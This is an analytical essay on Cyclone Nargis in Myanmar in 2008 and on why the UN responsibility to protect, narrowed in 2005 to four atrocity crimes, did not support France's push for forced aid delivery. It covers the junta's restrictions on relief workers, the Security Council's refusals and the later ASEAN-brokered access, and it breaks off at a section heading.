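# Cyclone Nargis and the failed attempt to extend the responsibility to protect to disasters

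## How the responsibility to protect came to cover four crimes and not disasters, 2001 to 2005

In May 2008 Cyclone Nargis killed about 140,000 people in Myanmar, and the military junta kept most foreign relief workers away from the survivors. Bernard Kouchner, then France's foreign minister, wanted the UN Security Council to invoke the responsibility to protect and impose aid deliveries. Other governments refused. According to *Testing Boundaries* (Junk 2015), the prevailing view was that the doctrine covered four crimes, and that a government's failed response to a storm was not one of them.

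The responsibility to protect is a commitment that UN member states made at a summit in New York in September 2005. Each state undertook to protect its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and the states together said they were ready to act through the UN where a government manifestly fails to do so. The idea dated from 2001, and its first version had expressly covered natural catastrophes. Kouchner was therefore asking for a part of the original proposal that governments had left out.

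### What the UN Charter allows

The doctrine rests on the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. Under Article 2(4), states may not threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. The exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack (Article 51) and force that the Security Council authorises. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except where the Council is enforcing the peace. Under a wider customary rule of non-intervention, one state may not coerce another over matters that the other is free to decide for itself. These ordinarily include whom a government lets across its border, even after a cyclone.

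Chapter VII of the Charter gives the Council its coercive powers. To use them, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then impose measures short of force, such as embargoes and the cutting of diplomatic relations (Article 41), or authorise military action (Article 42), and its decisions bind every member state. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and in the 1990s the Council interpreted the phrase broadly. Junk recalls that when the Council authorised a multinational force for Rwanda in 1994, it reasoned that the size of the humanitarian crisis threatened peace and security in the region.

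Getting enough votes is the harder obstacle. A resolution of this kind needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention is not a veto, so a permanent member can let a resolution pass without supporting it.

Chapters VI and VIII also matter for the 2005 text. Chapter VI deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes. Chapter VIII deals with regional organisations, which may settle disputes among their members but need the Council's authorisation before taking enforcement action.

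### The 2001 report and its catastrophe clause

The UN Security Council refused to act against the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, and NATO went to war in Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's authority. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, asked the General Assembly how states should respond to another Rwanda if they regarded humanitarian intervention as an assault on sovereignty. Canada responded by setting up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty in September 2000, with twelve members from the global North and South. Its co-chairs were Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat.

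Evans proposed the phrase "the responsibility to protect" at the Commission's first meeting. He explains in *The Birth of R2P* (Evans 2026) that he wanted to get away from the "right of humanitarian intervention", an idea that Kouchner had launched in the late 1980s and that much of the global South detested. The new phrase began with the people in danger and the duties of their own government. Outsiders came second, and they were to try prevention and diplomacy before any use of soldiers.

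The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001) stated as basic principles that sovereignty implies responsibility and that a state has the primary responsibility for protecting its own people. Under these principles, where a population suffers serious harm from internal war, insurgency, repression or state failure, and the state is unwilling or unable to stop it, non-intervention gives way to an international responsibility to protect.

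The commissioners required much more for military intervention. Their default was non-intervention, which they compared to the physician's rule of first doing no harm, and they allowed exceptions only if six criteria were met. One was just cause, which set the threshold of harm, and another was right authority, which concerned the body that may authorise force. The other four were precautionary: the main purpose must be to halt or avert suffering, there must be reasonable grounds for thinking that lesser measures would fail, the force must be the minimum necessary, and it must have a reasonable chance of succeeding without making matters worse.

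The commissioners accepted two forms of just cause. The first was large-scale loss of life, actual or expected, that resulted from deliberate state action, state neglect or inability to act, or the failure of the state. The second was large-scale ethnic cleansing, also actual or expected. The commissioners declined to put a number on "large scale". They did not require genocidal intent, and they thought it made no basic moral difference whether a state or some other actor was putting people at risk.

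They then listed six kinds of situation that would typically meet the threshold. The last was "overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes", where the state was unwilling or unable to cope or to call for assistance, and significant loss of life was occurring or threatened. The clause did not require anyone to have committed a crime. It could cover a government that was too poor or disorganised to cope, as well as a hostile one that let people die because it would not ask for help.

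The catastrophe clause fits rather awkwardly with the rest of the report. It does not appear in the synopsis, where the commissioners set out the doctrine as they wanted governments to read it. Their general principle covers war, repression and state failure but does not mention storms or earthquakes, and their duty of prevention concerns man-made crises. When they described the exceptions that governments had accepted in consultations, they spoke of "cases of violence" that shock the conscience. The commissioners seem to have derived the clause from their own threshold. By that reasoning, if very many people are dying and their state will not or cannot help, the cause of death should not matter much. The argument is respectable, but it had less political support than the parts of the report written in response to Rwanda and Kosovo. The co-chairs recorded in their foreword that some members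 had wanted a wider range of thresholds and others a narrower one.

The commissioners refused to count systematic racial discrimination or the imprisonment of political opponents as grounds for military force, though they thought sanctions might suit such cases. They took the same view of military coups. Even if a cyclone met the threshold, a military intervention would still have had to meet the other five criteria, including reasonable prospects of success. That criterion is hard to meet for an army that plans to distribute food in a country whose government does not want it there.

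The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty took a bolder position on who could authorise force than any later text did. It held that no body was better suited to do so than the Security Council, and that anyone contemplating intervention should ask the Council first. It expected the Council to find the necessary threat to the peace in most conscience-shocking cases, even those within one state's borders. It asked the five permanent members to agree not to veto resolutions that had majority support when their own vital interests were not at stake. If the Council still failed to act, the matter could go to the General Assembly in emergency session, or a regional organisation could act and seek the Council's approval afterwards. The commissioners warned that states might otherwise act on their own and damage the UN's standing. Evans describes the wording of this warning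 as a compromise that he and the American commissioner, Lee Hamilton, reached in a back room in the final hour of the final meeting.

### How the clause fell out, 2004 to 2005

The report appeared within three months of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when few governments had time to consider it. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 then damaged support for the idea, because the United States had given rescuing the Iraqi people as one of its reasons for war. Murthy and Kurtz (2015), in *International Responsibility as Solidarity*, studied the negotiations that led to the 2005 text, using government statements and interviews with officials. They describe a fear, strongest in the global South but not confined to it, that powerful states would use talk of responsible sovereignty as cover for regime change.

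In 2003 Annan appointed sixteen former ministers, diplomats and officials to a High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, to recommend reforms to a summit in 2005. Evans was a member and made the responsibility to protect his priority. In December 2004 the Panel endorsed the responsibility as an emerging norm, for cases of "genocide and other large-scale killing, ethnic cleansing or serious violations of humanitarian law" that governments had proved powerless or unwilling to prevent.

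That formula omits the catastrophe clause, and one change of wording largely explains how. The Panel wrote of large-scale killing where the Commission had written of large-scale loss of life. A flood can cause loss of life, but killing is done by people, so the new wording excluded natural disasters from the trigger without naming them.

*Constructing the Responsibility to Protect* (Pollentine 2012), a doctoral thesis based on interviews and documents, reports that two of the Panel's members, Qian Qichen of China and Yevgeny Primakov of Russia, were dubious about the whole idea, and that others needed persuading. Evans and the British diplomat David Hannay did much of the final drafting. To win agreement, the Panel tied the doctrine exclusively to the Security Council and gave up the Commission's fallback routes. Pollentine judges that the Panel also defined the threshold to meet a political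 need to keep the doctrine narrow.

In March 2005 Annan narrowed the doctrine again, to genocide, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, in the report that served as the starting point for negotiations among governments. He also moved it from his chapter on the use of force to a section on the rule of law, in a chapter on human dignity. He did this partly to balance the chapters, but Pollentine found that Annan's staff also hoped to loosen the doctrine's association with humanitarian intervention. War crimes were added during the negotiations, bringing the list to four.

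The catastrophe clause was already absent from the text on which governments began work for the summit. The Panel and Annan, both writing for sceptical states, had left it out, and the governments decided not to restore it.

In the first weeks of 2005, China's ambassador warned against "hasty" judgements that a state was unable or unwilling to protect its people, and wanted the Council to consider each case separately and carefully. Russia's ambassador accepted that mass atrocities could be a reason for outside interference if the Council authorised it, but insisted that the Charter needed neither revision nor a new interpretation. Evans recalls that a small group of developing countries, joined by Russia, made a last effort to resist any limit on sovereignty. He says support for the responsibility to protect came from the European Union, the United States (rather late), several Latin American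 governments, and above all the states of sub-Saharan Africa, led by South Africa. Canada's prime minister, Paul Martin, telephoned or met wavering leaders, notably India's.

Governments that feared abuse saw each additional trigger as another pretext for intervention. A disaster clause would have been an especially broad one, since disasters are frequent, strike poor countries hardest, and often overwhelm governments through no fault of their own. Murthy and Kurtz argue that agreement became possible because the negotiators changed the meaning of the doctrine. It had begun as a debate about intervention against abusive states. By September it had become largely an offer of assistance to, and solidarity with, states that faced violence from others, and the Council was left to decide case by case what to do without a government's consent. States already assisted each other after disasters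 with the consent of the government concerned, so a disaster clause would have added only the possibility of acting without it.

Some of the doctrine's supporters also preferred a short list. Evans had co-chaired the Commission that wrote the catastrophe clause, and at the time of the summit he led the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation. Yet in a text published by the Group, he advised great caution about "even floating the idea" of extending the doctrine to environmental emergencies. He accepted that, in ordinary English, the phrase "responsibility to protect" can apply to natural disasters, but he worried that such extensions would make the doctrine less attractive in principle and harder to apply.

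Ramesh Thakur, another of the twelve commissioners, argued in *Burma and the responsibility to protect* (E-International Relations, 2008) that governments had dropped the clause after it appeared in the original report, so the 2005 consensus covered only atrocity crimes that delinquent governments actively commit. The omission is weaker evidence of what states wanted than a recorded vote against the clause would have been, but the wording they adopted makes up for much of that weakness.

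### Paragraphs 138 and 139

The UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005), resolution A/RES/60/1, covers almost everything the UN does. Two of its paragraphs set out the responsibility to protect, and a third supports the UN's adviser on the prevention of genocide. Auger (2011), in *The Responsibility to Protect*, notes that these paragraphs don't appear until page 30 of 38, and that negotiators removed important details of the original proposal at the last minute. Evans considers the outcome a triumph but calls the drafting "an almost impenetrable dog's breakfast", though it can be understood if read slowly.

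Paragraph 138 is about each state's duty to the people on its own territory.

- Each individual state has the responsibility to protect its populations from the four crimes. The word is "populations", so the duty extends to refugees, migrants and stateless people as well as citizens.
- The responsibility includes preventing the crimes and their incitement, by appropriate and necessary means.
- The heads of state and government accept this responsibility and say that they will act in accordance with it. The acceptance is unqualified.
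- The international community "should, as appropriate" encourage and help states to exercise the responsibility, and should support the UN in setting up an early warning capability. Here the language is already softer.

Paragraph 139 is about everybody else, and its two opening sentences differ in a way that is easy to miss.

- The international community, acting through the UN, "also has the responsibility" to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means, under Chapters VI and VIII of the Charter, to help protect populations from the four crimes. This is the only responsibility that the paragraph gives to outsiders.
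- For stronger measures the noun disappears. The governments write that they are "prepared to take collective action" that is "timely and decisive", using the Security Council's powers under the Charter, among them those in Chapter VII. They will do so "on a case-by-case basis", and in cooperation with regional organisations where appropriate.
- Two conditions govern that readiness. Peaceful means must be inadequate, and national authorities must be "manifestly failing" to protect their populations from the four crimes.
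- The General Assembly is to continue its consideration of the doctrine and its implications, bearing in mind the Charter and international law.
- The governments also intend, as necessary and appropriate, to help states build the capacity to protect their populations from the four crimes, and to assist states under stress before conflict breaks out.

Being prepared to act is a much weaker commitment than being responsible for acting, and the difference was deliberate. Pollentine reports that John Bolton, the American ambassador, wrote to his colleagues on 30 August 2005 that any responsibility other states had was of a different character from that of the state concerned. The phrase "case-by-case basis" gave China what it had been asking for since January. It also leaves the Council free to act in one country and not in another without breaking any promise.

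"Manifest failure" replaced the Commission's "unwilling or unable" and seems to set a higher bar, because the failure has to be plain to see, whereas outsiders may only suspect that a state is unable to protect its people. Luck, the first UN special adviser on the responsibility to protect, interprets the condition in *Building a Norm* (2010) as a failure to protect populations from the four specified crimes. A government that manifestly fails to protect its people from hunger or flooding does not meet it on that ground alone.

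When Thakur quoted the sentence in 2008 for E-International Relations, his version lacked the references to Chapter VII and to a case-by-case approach, and it stopped at the word "populations", just before the list of crimes. He named the four crimes a little further on, so his own view was clear. But on its own, the shortened sentence reads as a promise to act whenever a government fails to protect its people from any harm.

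The drafters listed all four crimes once in paragraph 138 and four times in paragraph 139, never with "such as" or "including" before them. This is the best textual evidence that the governments meant the list to be closed. The crimes are hard to read as examples to which disasters such as cyclones could later be added.

### The four crimes

The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. These acts include killing members of the group and deliberately inflicting conditions of life meant to destroy it. The definition requires this intent regardless of how many people die.

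War crimes are serious violations of the laws of armed conflict, such as murdering prisoners or deliberately attacking civilians. An act can be a war crime only if it is connected to an armed conflict.

Ethnic cleansing is the only one of the four crimes that no treaty defines as a separate crime. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty described it as the effort to reduce or eliminate a group's presence in an area through systematic killing, physical removal, terror that makes people flee, or rape for political ends. Prosecutors generally charge such acts as war crimes or crimes against humanity, and sometimes as genocide.

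A crime against humanity is a listed act, such as murder or extermination, committed by someone who knows it is part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against civilians. It does not require a war or an intent to destroy a group.

These definitions hardly apply to a natural disaster in peacetime, which is not itself a crime. War crimes require a war, and genocide and ethnic cleansing require a targeted group. Only crimes against humanity could plausibly cover a government that withholds help from its own people at large, and then only if withholding it amounts to an attack on them. Thakur thought in 2008 that, at first sight, the category did apply to the junta. Because disasters were left out in 2005, Kouchner could not appeal to the cyclone alone, as he might have under the Commission's report, and would have had to argue that the junta's response was a crime against humanity.

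### A political commitment and no new right to use force

The Assembly adopted the text by consensus (Sulyok 2014, *Interpretative Challenges in the 2005 World Summit Outcome*). This gives it political weight, since any government that resists the doctrine has to explain what it agreed to in 2005. But the text is not a treaty, and General Assembly resolutions of this sort are recommendations to states. Participants at a conference concluded that the language of the two paragraphs fell short of a new binding norm, according to a 2008 report by the Stanley Center, an American policy foundation.

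Several of the duties already bind states under the Genocide Convention and the laws of war. But the governments added no exception to the ban on force. The collective action they contemplated must go through the Security Council in accordance with the Charter, so it still requires a threat to the peace, nine votes and no veto. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* notes that neither the Panel's report nor Annan's claimed any basis for force other than the Council's authorisation as a last resort. The governments also left out the Commission's six criteria and its proposal for restraint in the use of the veto.

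Because the governments left Chapter VII as it was, they also took no power away from the Security Council. Pollentine remarks that a narrow threshold restricts less than it appears to, because the Council keeps its ordinary mandate for peace and security. If the Council judged that the aftermath of a cyclone threatened the peace, it could impose measures without mentioning the responsibility to protect, much as it had treated a humanitarian crisis as a threat to the peace in 1994. In 2008 a French resolution would have faced the same votes and vetoes whether or not it invoked the doctrine. The doctrine could have helped supporters of intervention argue that reluctant governments had already promised to act in such a case, but those governments had made no such promise about disasters.

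Writers still disagree about how far the 2005 text fell short of the original. Fowler (2023), in *Strong Brand, Weak Norm*, calls it a significantly weaker version built on traditional notions of sovereignty, and Hehir, in *Ten Years After The World Summit What Has R2P Achieved?*, calls it a diluted one that affirmed a discredited status quo. Evans rejects this criticism. He concedes that the criteria for military action were lost but maintains that every really critical theme survived. He has a case on mass atrocities, since states did accept in principle that a government's treatment of its own people can concern others. But his critics are plainly right that the 2005 text narrowed the range of catastrophes that could trigger action, as a comparison of the two lists shows. The columns are not perfectly parallel, because the Commission's thresholds applied only to military intervention,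 while the 2005 text covers every kind of collective action through the Council.

| Situation or condition | 2001 report: ground for military intervention | 2005 text: ground for collective action |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide | Yes, with large-scale loss of life, actual or threatened | Yes |
| War crimes | Yes, if they involve large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing | Yes |
| Ethnic cleansing | Yes, on a large scale | Yes |
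| Crimes against humanity | Yes, if they involve large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing | Yes |
| Mass starvation or civil war after a state collapses | Yes | Only if one of the four crimes is involved |
| Overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophe | Yes, if the state is unwilling or unable to cope or to call for assistance, and significant loss of life is occurring or threatened | No, unless the authorities' conduct amounts to one of the four crimes |
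| Repression short of killing or ethnic cleansing | No, though sanctions may be appropriate | Only if it amounts to a crime against humanity |
| Required failure by the state | Unwilling or unable to halt or avert the harm | Manifest failure to protect from the four crimes, with peaceful means inadequate |
| If the Security Council does not act | General Assembly in emergency session, or a regional organisation that seeks approval afterwards | No alternative route |

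## The cyclone, the blocked aid and the French proposal, May to June 2008

### The storm and the toll

Cyclone Nargis struck southern Myanmar on 2 and 3 May 2008. It damaged Yangon, the largest city, but the worst damage was in the Irrawaddy Delta, a low region of canals and rice fields. A storm surge about twelve feet high swept over whole villages there and caused most of the early deaths. It also spoiled drinking water and food stocks, so the survivors needed help within days, and in many places only boats or helicopters could bring it.

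In *Is the Failure to Respond Appropriately to a Natural Disaster a Crime against Humanity?* (2010), Stuart Ford reconstructed what happened next, mainly from newspaper reports and aid agencies' statements. Ford, who had earlier prosecuted former Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia, warned that a formal criminal investigation would probably find that events were more complicated. He also drew on a joint assessment by the UN, Myanmar's government and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional organisation that includes Myanmar. According to the assessment's estimates, the storm severely affected 2.4 million people, displaced more than 800,000 and destroyed 450,000 houses. More than half of the households in the worst-hit areas said they had lost all their stored food.

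Estimates of the death toll rose for weeks. State television first reported 3,934 deaths. By 7 May the government estimated 22,500 dead and 41,000 missing. A week later it put the dead at 34,273, while the UN thought as many as 60,000 might have died. The government eventually estimated that at least 134,000 people had died or disappeared. When Kouchner made his proposal on 7 May, the official total of dead and missing was less than half the eventual one, although an American diplomat in Yangon was already suggesting that more than 100,000 had died.

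The junta held a referendum on a new constitution on 10 May, as planned, and postponed the vote by two weeks only in the worst-hit areas. Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, thought it "may be prudent" to concentrate on the emergency instead, according to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2008). Critics feared that soldiers would guard polling stations when they could be rescuing survivors. The junta announced that 92 per cent of voters had approved the constitution.

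The referendum had also strained relations with the Security Council before anyone there knew of the cyclone. On 2 May the Council adopted a statement asking for an inclusive and credible vote, and Myanmar's ambassador called it "highly objectionable" the same day.

### What the junta refused, delayed and allowed

The junta was more willing to accept supplies than foreign relief workers. By 7 May UN disaster assessment officials were waiting for visas, and the junta was refusing to admit a team from the United States Agency for International Development. On 9 May it announced that it would accept goods but no foreign relief workers, and that it had turned back an aircraft with a search-and-rescue team on board, which Junk identifies as Qatari. By 14 May fewer than half of the 100 or more UN staff who had applied for visas had received them.

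For about three weeks the junta kept all foreigners out of the delta, including aid workers it had already admitted to the country on visas. Police ran checkpoints on the roads, turned back foreigners who had no permit, and warned Burmese travellers not to hand out aid themselves. Médecins Sans Frontières and Save the Children, which already worked in Myanmar, did get small numbers of people into the affected areas, according to the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Cyclone Nargis and the Responsibility to Protect* (2008). These were presumably Burmese staff.

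Foreign armed forces had the equipment the delta most needed, but they were the source of help the junta trusted least. The junta turned down an American offer of warships and aircraft to deliver aid and look for the missing. It also rejected help from French, British and Indian naval vessels, which were in position by 8 May. On the same day, a Thai-brokered deal for an American military transport plane to bring in supplies collapsed, apparently because the generals suspected the United States' motives. They later allowed some American relief flights to land. By 13 May the United States had a dozen transport helicopters within reach of the delta and another dozen on the way. The junta had committed seven helicopters and 80 ships, which the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, considered very few for the task.

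The junta let some supplies in but wanted to control who distributed them. It held up a shipment of high-energy biscuits for a day over this issue, and around 9 May it seized food and equipment that the World Food Programme had flown in. Ford writes that it took everything the agency had brought into the country, while Junk counts two air deliveries. UNICEF, the Red Cross and other organisations reported at the same time that they could deliver aid. Of six planeloads that arrived on 16 May, four went to the military and two directly to non-governmental organisations. Relief organisations also accused soldiers of stealing or selling supplies, and of keeping the good rice and giving survivors rotten rice. Ford treats these as allegations, and few people could check them because foreigners were forbidden to follow shipments to their destination.

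Agencies published several figures for how much aid was reaching survivors. These are easy to confuse because some measure aid against what survivors needed, while others count the people who had received any. *Update Report No. 4* (2008), from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, includes one figure from the UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs.

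| Date in May 2008 | What the agencies measured | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Needed aid that the junta was letting in (World Food Programme) | 10 per cent | Ford |
| About 12 | Needed aid that the junta was letting in (UN humanitarian office and Oxfam, separately) | A quarter at most | Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect |
| About 13 | Food for the most urgent needs that the World Food Programme could ship in | 20 per cent | Ford |
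| 13 | People in need whom aid had reached | Less than a third | Security Council Report |
| 16 | People whom UN agencies had reached | About 100,000 | Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect |
| About 24 | Storm victims whom aid had reached | A quarter of 2.4 million | Ford |

The share of survivors reached appears to fall from a third to a quarter between 13 and 24 May, probably because the estimated number of people affected rose. In mid-May the usual estimate was 1.2 to 1.9 million, a third of which is roughly 400,000 to 630,000. A quarter of the later estimate, 2.4 million, is 600,000. By either estimate, most survivors had received nothing after three weeks. The junta maintained that it had promptly delivered relief to all of them, and on 24 May it declared the emergency phase over.

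### What France asked for

Within days of the storm, Kouchner told the French parliament that the junta was refusing entry to rescuers and wanted to distribute the aid money itself. His answer was published on 7 May as the Assemblée nationale's *Question au Gouvernement n° 488*. The same day, he told reporters that France was exploring at the UN whether it could "implement the responsibility to protect". He said that food, boats and relief teams were already in place, and that he wanted a resolution that "authorizes the delivery and imposes this on the Burmese government".

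French diplomats then sought three things in New York. The most modest was a Security Council briefing by John Holmes, the UN's humanitarian chief, which France requested on 7 May. Junk states that the Council granted this request, whereas Security Council Report says that the United States and Britain supported it and some other members rejected it. AFP's *Security Council divided on response to Myanmar cyclone* (2008) probably explains the discrepancy. It reports that the British ambassador John Sawers, who chaired the Council that month, said members had decided that Holmes would not brief them. Holmes would instead brief UN member states in the Trusteeship Council, a separate UN body, when he launched an appeal for donations on 9 May.

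Holmes spoke to governments, but not in the forum that France had requested. Two weeks later another agency report, AFP's *Myanmar* (2008), stated that the French ambassador, Jean-Maurice Ripert, had "tried and failed" to secure the Security Council briefing. The forum mattered because briefing the Council would have meant treating the aftermath of a storm as the Council's business, which China and others denied it was.

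France also wanted a resolution, but it quickly scaled back its aims. The US Embassy in Paris reported in its cable *Burma* (2008) that on 9 May a French foreign ministry official still expected France to press for one that would allow aid in regardless of Burmese objections. Lee (2008) reports in *"Responsibility to Protect" Does Not Apply to Myanmar* that on 12 May France's deputy ambassador said it might "introduce a text" the next day. The two versions described later that week would not have imposed anything on Myanmar. By 14 May diplomats were discussing a text, but Security Council Report understood that it might only appeal to states to offer aid and urge the junta to set up a body to coordinate deliveries. On 16 May the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect described the French proposal as a call on Myanmar to permit unfettered access.

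Kouchner told parliament, in an answer published on 14 May as the Assemblée nationale's *Question au Gouvernement n° 512*, that France had submitted a preliminary draft. He said some Council members supported it, but China, Russia and South Africa refused. He complained that France still had no right of access despite the 2005 commitment, and called this a real step backwards. The Council never voted on the draft. Ford reports that the United States and some European governments had also considered seeking a resolution to deliver aid without consent, and apparently gave up when it became clear that China would veto one.

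The third request was for a presidential statement, which the Council issues only if all its members agree. Junk writes that France proposed one calling on Myanmar to allow unhindered humanitarian access, and that members rejected it. In a summary for June, Security Council Report's *Status Update* (2008) recorded only that the proposal to act under the responsibility to protect had met "considerable resistance".

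Kouchner had little support elsewhere either. European Union ministers met on 13 May but did not reach a consensus on his proposal. The European Parliament did cite the responsibility to protect, and asked Britain, as president of the Security Council, to put Myanmar on the agenda. President Nicolas Sarkozy did not publicly back the call for a forceful response. An official at the French foreign ministry later told Junk that this had been Kouchner's own cause, without wider backing from the ministry or the French public.

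### The ship offshore and the article in *Le Monde*

France kept a naval ship near Myanmar during these talks. *Burma Blues*, from the German broadcaster DW, describes a vessel with three helicopters and 1,500 tonnes of food and medicine, including enough food for 100,000 people for two weeks. Kouchner told parliament that France could deliver 1.5 million tonnes, which was evidently a slip. Myanmar's ambassador to the UN accused France of sending a warship. Ripert insisted that the ship carried relief, and warned that refusing to help people in danger could become a crime against humanity. According to Junk, he also said that France "could send men", which would not have reassured a suspicious government.

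On 19 May Kouchner published an opinion article in *Le Monde*. Business Recorder's *France sees UNSC 'cowardice'* (2008) reports that he accused Council members who declined to press the junta of cowardice. He protested that France was accused of meddling in a sovereign state's affairs when it denounced the impending deaths of thousands more civilians.

In the same article he gave up his legal argument. He accepted that governments had adopted the responsibility to protect with armed conflicts in mind, and that it therefore did not apply to Myanmar. He relied instead on a 1988 UN resolution that calls leaving disaster victims without assistance an offence to human dignity. The resolution invites states in need to make the work of aid groups easier but does not compel them to.

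Kouchner later withdrew his claim that the responsibility to protect applied, but not his demand that the Security Council act. Thakur's article for E-International Relations is therefore only partly right that Kouchner retracted his call as inappropriate where there was no conflict. Junk even reads the *Le Monde* article as making his call for forceful intervention explicit. On 22 May Ripert was still saying that France would go back to the Council if aid did not reach the survivors within a few days.

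Kouchner also conceded more than he needed to, since a crime against humanity does not require a war. A later section covers whether withholding aid could be such a crime.

### How access opened

Ban had been trying to persuade the junta since the first week. He wrote to its leader, Senior General Than Shwe, and telephoned him repeatedly, but Than Shwe would not take his calls. On 12 May Ban publicly expressed "immense frustration" and met donors and ASEAN representatives to look for ways to speed up deliveries. The junta agreed in principle that day to let in an ASEAN team to assess the damage. It also admitted some senior visitors, including the EU's aid commissioner, Louis Michel. Thailand's prime minister came on 14 May to argue for admitting foreign aid workers, but the junta made no concession.

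ASEAN made the first real progress. Its foreign ministers met in Singapore on 19 May, and the junta agreed to let the organisation coordinate foreign aid but still refused international aid workers unfettered access, according to DW's *Mourning Period Announced in Myanmar*. The arrangement let more help enter through Myanmar's neighbours. On the same day the junta flew Holmes to the delta for a short tour, though Fox News reported that it was still keeping the UN's other foreign staff out.

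Ban arrived that week and toured the disaster area on 22 May. In New York, Ripert said the only improvement was one small helicopter that had begun flying for the World Food Programme that day. Ban then met Than Shwe in Naypyidaw, the capital, and by 24 May had secured his agreement to admit aid workers of any nationality. Than Shwe also agreed that Yangon's airport could serve as an international hub for aid, DW reported. The first foreign aid workers entered the devastated areas on 27 May, nearly four weeks after the storm.

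The UN, ASEAN and the government then worked together on the relief effort through a joint body, the Tripartite Core Group, which produced the damage assessment that Ford cites. ASEAN acted as an intermediary between the government and the UN. Unlike Kouchner's proposal of 7 May, this arrangement depended entirely on the junta's consent.

The junta relaxed its controls only partly. In early June aid groups still had to apply for special permits to travel to the delta, and complained that it was hard to coordinate their work. By the middle of the month the government had issued a directive that effectively required officials to accompany all foreign aid workers. It was also emptying camps and shelters and sending survivors back to their villages, even where their houses no longer existed. Amnesty International identified more than 30 instances of forced displacement and suspected many more.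 Ford thinks the junta wanted to make the disaster look smaller.

### Whether a second wave of deaths came

In May the case for urgency rested largely on the deaths that might follow the storm. Ban warned on 12 May that outbreaks of disease "could dwarf today's crisis", as UN News reported in *Response to cyclone in Myanmar 'unacceptably slow'*. Axel Poniatowski, a member of the French parliament, told Kouchner that international organisations estimated 1.5 million survivors could die within weeks. At the end of June, Prospect's *Against gunboat philanthropy* (2008), which opposed Kouchner's plan, still warned that epidemics might kill as many people as the storm had.

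These forecasts were probably far too high. Business Recorder put the dead and missing at 134,000 on 20 May, and the government was still using that figure in early June. Ford cites the joint assessment in support of it. If several hundred thousand more people had died, the total would almost certainly have risen. However, the junta had good reason to undercount, and a cyclone's toll may well omit people who died of dysentery a month later.

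Thakur's article for E-International Relations, written after Ban's visit, is consistent with this. He noted early signs that the consequences were less grim than feared, and he wrote of large numbers of deaths from the after-effects as a future possibility.

If the second wave did not come, relief workers whom the diplomats in New York rarely mentioned may deserve some of the credit. Prospect described many local Burmese organisations working in the delta, often with the cooperation of local authorities. Buddhist monks also ran relief efforts, and the agencies already in the country kept delivering what they could.

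A much smaller number of people may still have died because help came late. The official toll does not separate people who drowned from those who died afterwards for lack of clean water or medical care, so nobody can derive that number from it. The outcome does not show that the warnings were foolish, because in mid-May most survivors had received no aid, many lacked safe water, and decision-makers could not wait to see whether cholera would break out.

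### Whether the French threat helped

Two accounts of the French threat's effect on the junta contradict each other. Haacke (2009), in *Myanmar, the responsibility to protect, and the need for practical assistance*, doubts that the responsibility to protect applied but argues that Western countries used it to some effect as a rhetorical device. He says that talk of it increased the pressure on the junta and was crucial in pushing ASEAN to act as go-between. Thomas Matussek, then Germany's ambassador to the UN, told Junk in a 2013 interview that the French escalation had "delayed the delivery of humanitarian aid by several weeks".

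Haacke's account fits the order of events. The junta gave way to ASEAN and the UN rather than to the navies between 19 and 24 May, after nearly two weeks of French pressure and with foreign naval ships offshore. A government that feared an invasion might well have preferred neighbours who promised to respect its authority. But ASEAN and Ban were also pressing for access, and donors had pledged more than $150 million by 26 May. According to Junk, China, which usually shielded the junta, publicly criticised it and helped the diplomacy along. The order of events alone does not establish which of these pressures moved the generals.

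Matussek's view has support from people involved at the time. Holmes considered the French approach needlessly confrontational and thought it could undermine the UN in its negotiations with the junta. Security Council Report judged on 14 May that invoking the doctrine seemed to have strengthened opposition to Council action, and the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect concluded that it had harmed the aid effort. Most of this evidence, though, concerns the Security Council. It shows that Kouchner made a resolution less likely, but not that he made the junta slower to issue visas.

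A delay of "several weeks" is also hard to reconcile with the dates, because only twenty days passed between Kouchner's statement on 7 May and the arrival of the first foreign aid workers in the delta. The junta would have had to be about to open the delta when he spoke, but it was already holding up visas and refusing entry to American experts. Matussek was also recalling the episode five years later, and his government had disliked the French approach from the start. A delay of some days is easier to believe, particularly if the threat deepened the suspicions that had blocked the American transport flight.

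The referendum offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on the threat having helped or done harm. Voting in the worst-hit areas was due on 24 May, and the generals agreed to admit foreign aid workers just as the voting was ending. They may have wanted as few outsiders as possible in the country until it was over.

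## The reasons states gave for refusing

At least six of the Security Council's fifteen members openly opposed the French move. China, Russia, South Africa and Vietnam rebuffed France on 7 May, Charbonneau (2008) reported for Reuters, and Indonesia spoke against the idea the next day. Panama's ambassador said the Council should not deal with what was "a humanitarian issue right now", according to AFP's *West presses Myanmar on aid, China says don't play politics* (2008). China's deputy ambassador, Liu Zhenmin, told AFP and other reporters that most members agreed with him. He may have been right, but China did not need a majority to block France. With six members opposed, France needed the votes of all nine others, including Libya, and China could still have used its veto.

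The ambassadors tended to give several reasons in one breath, and some of the reasons were much better than others.

### Disasters and the closed list of crimes

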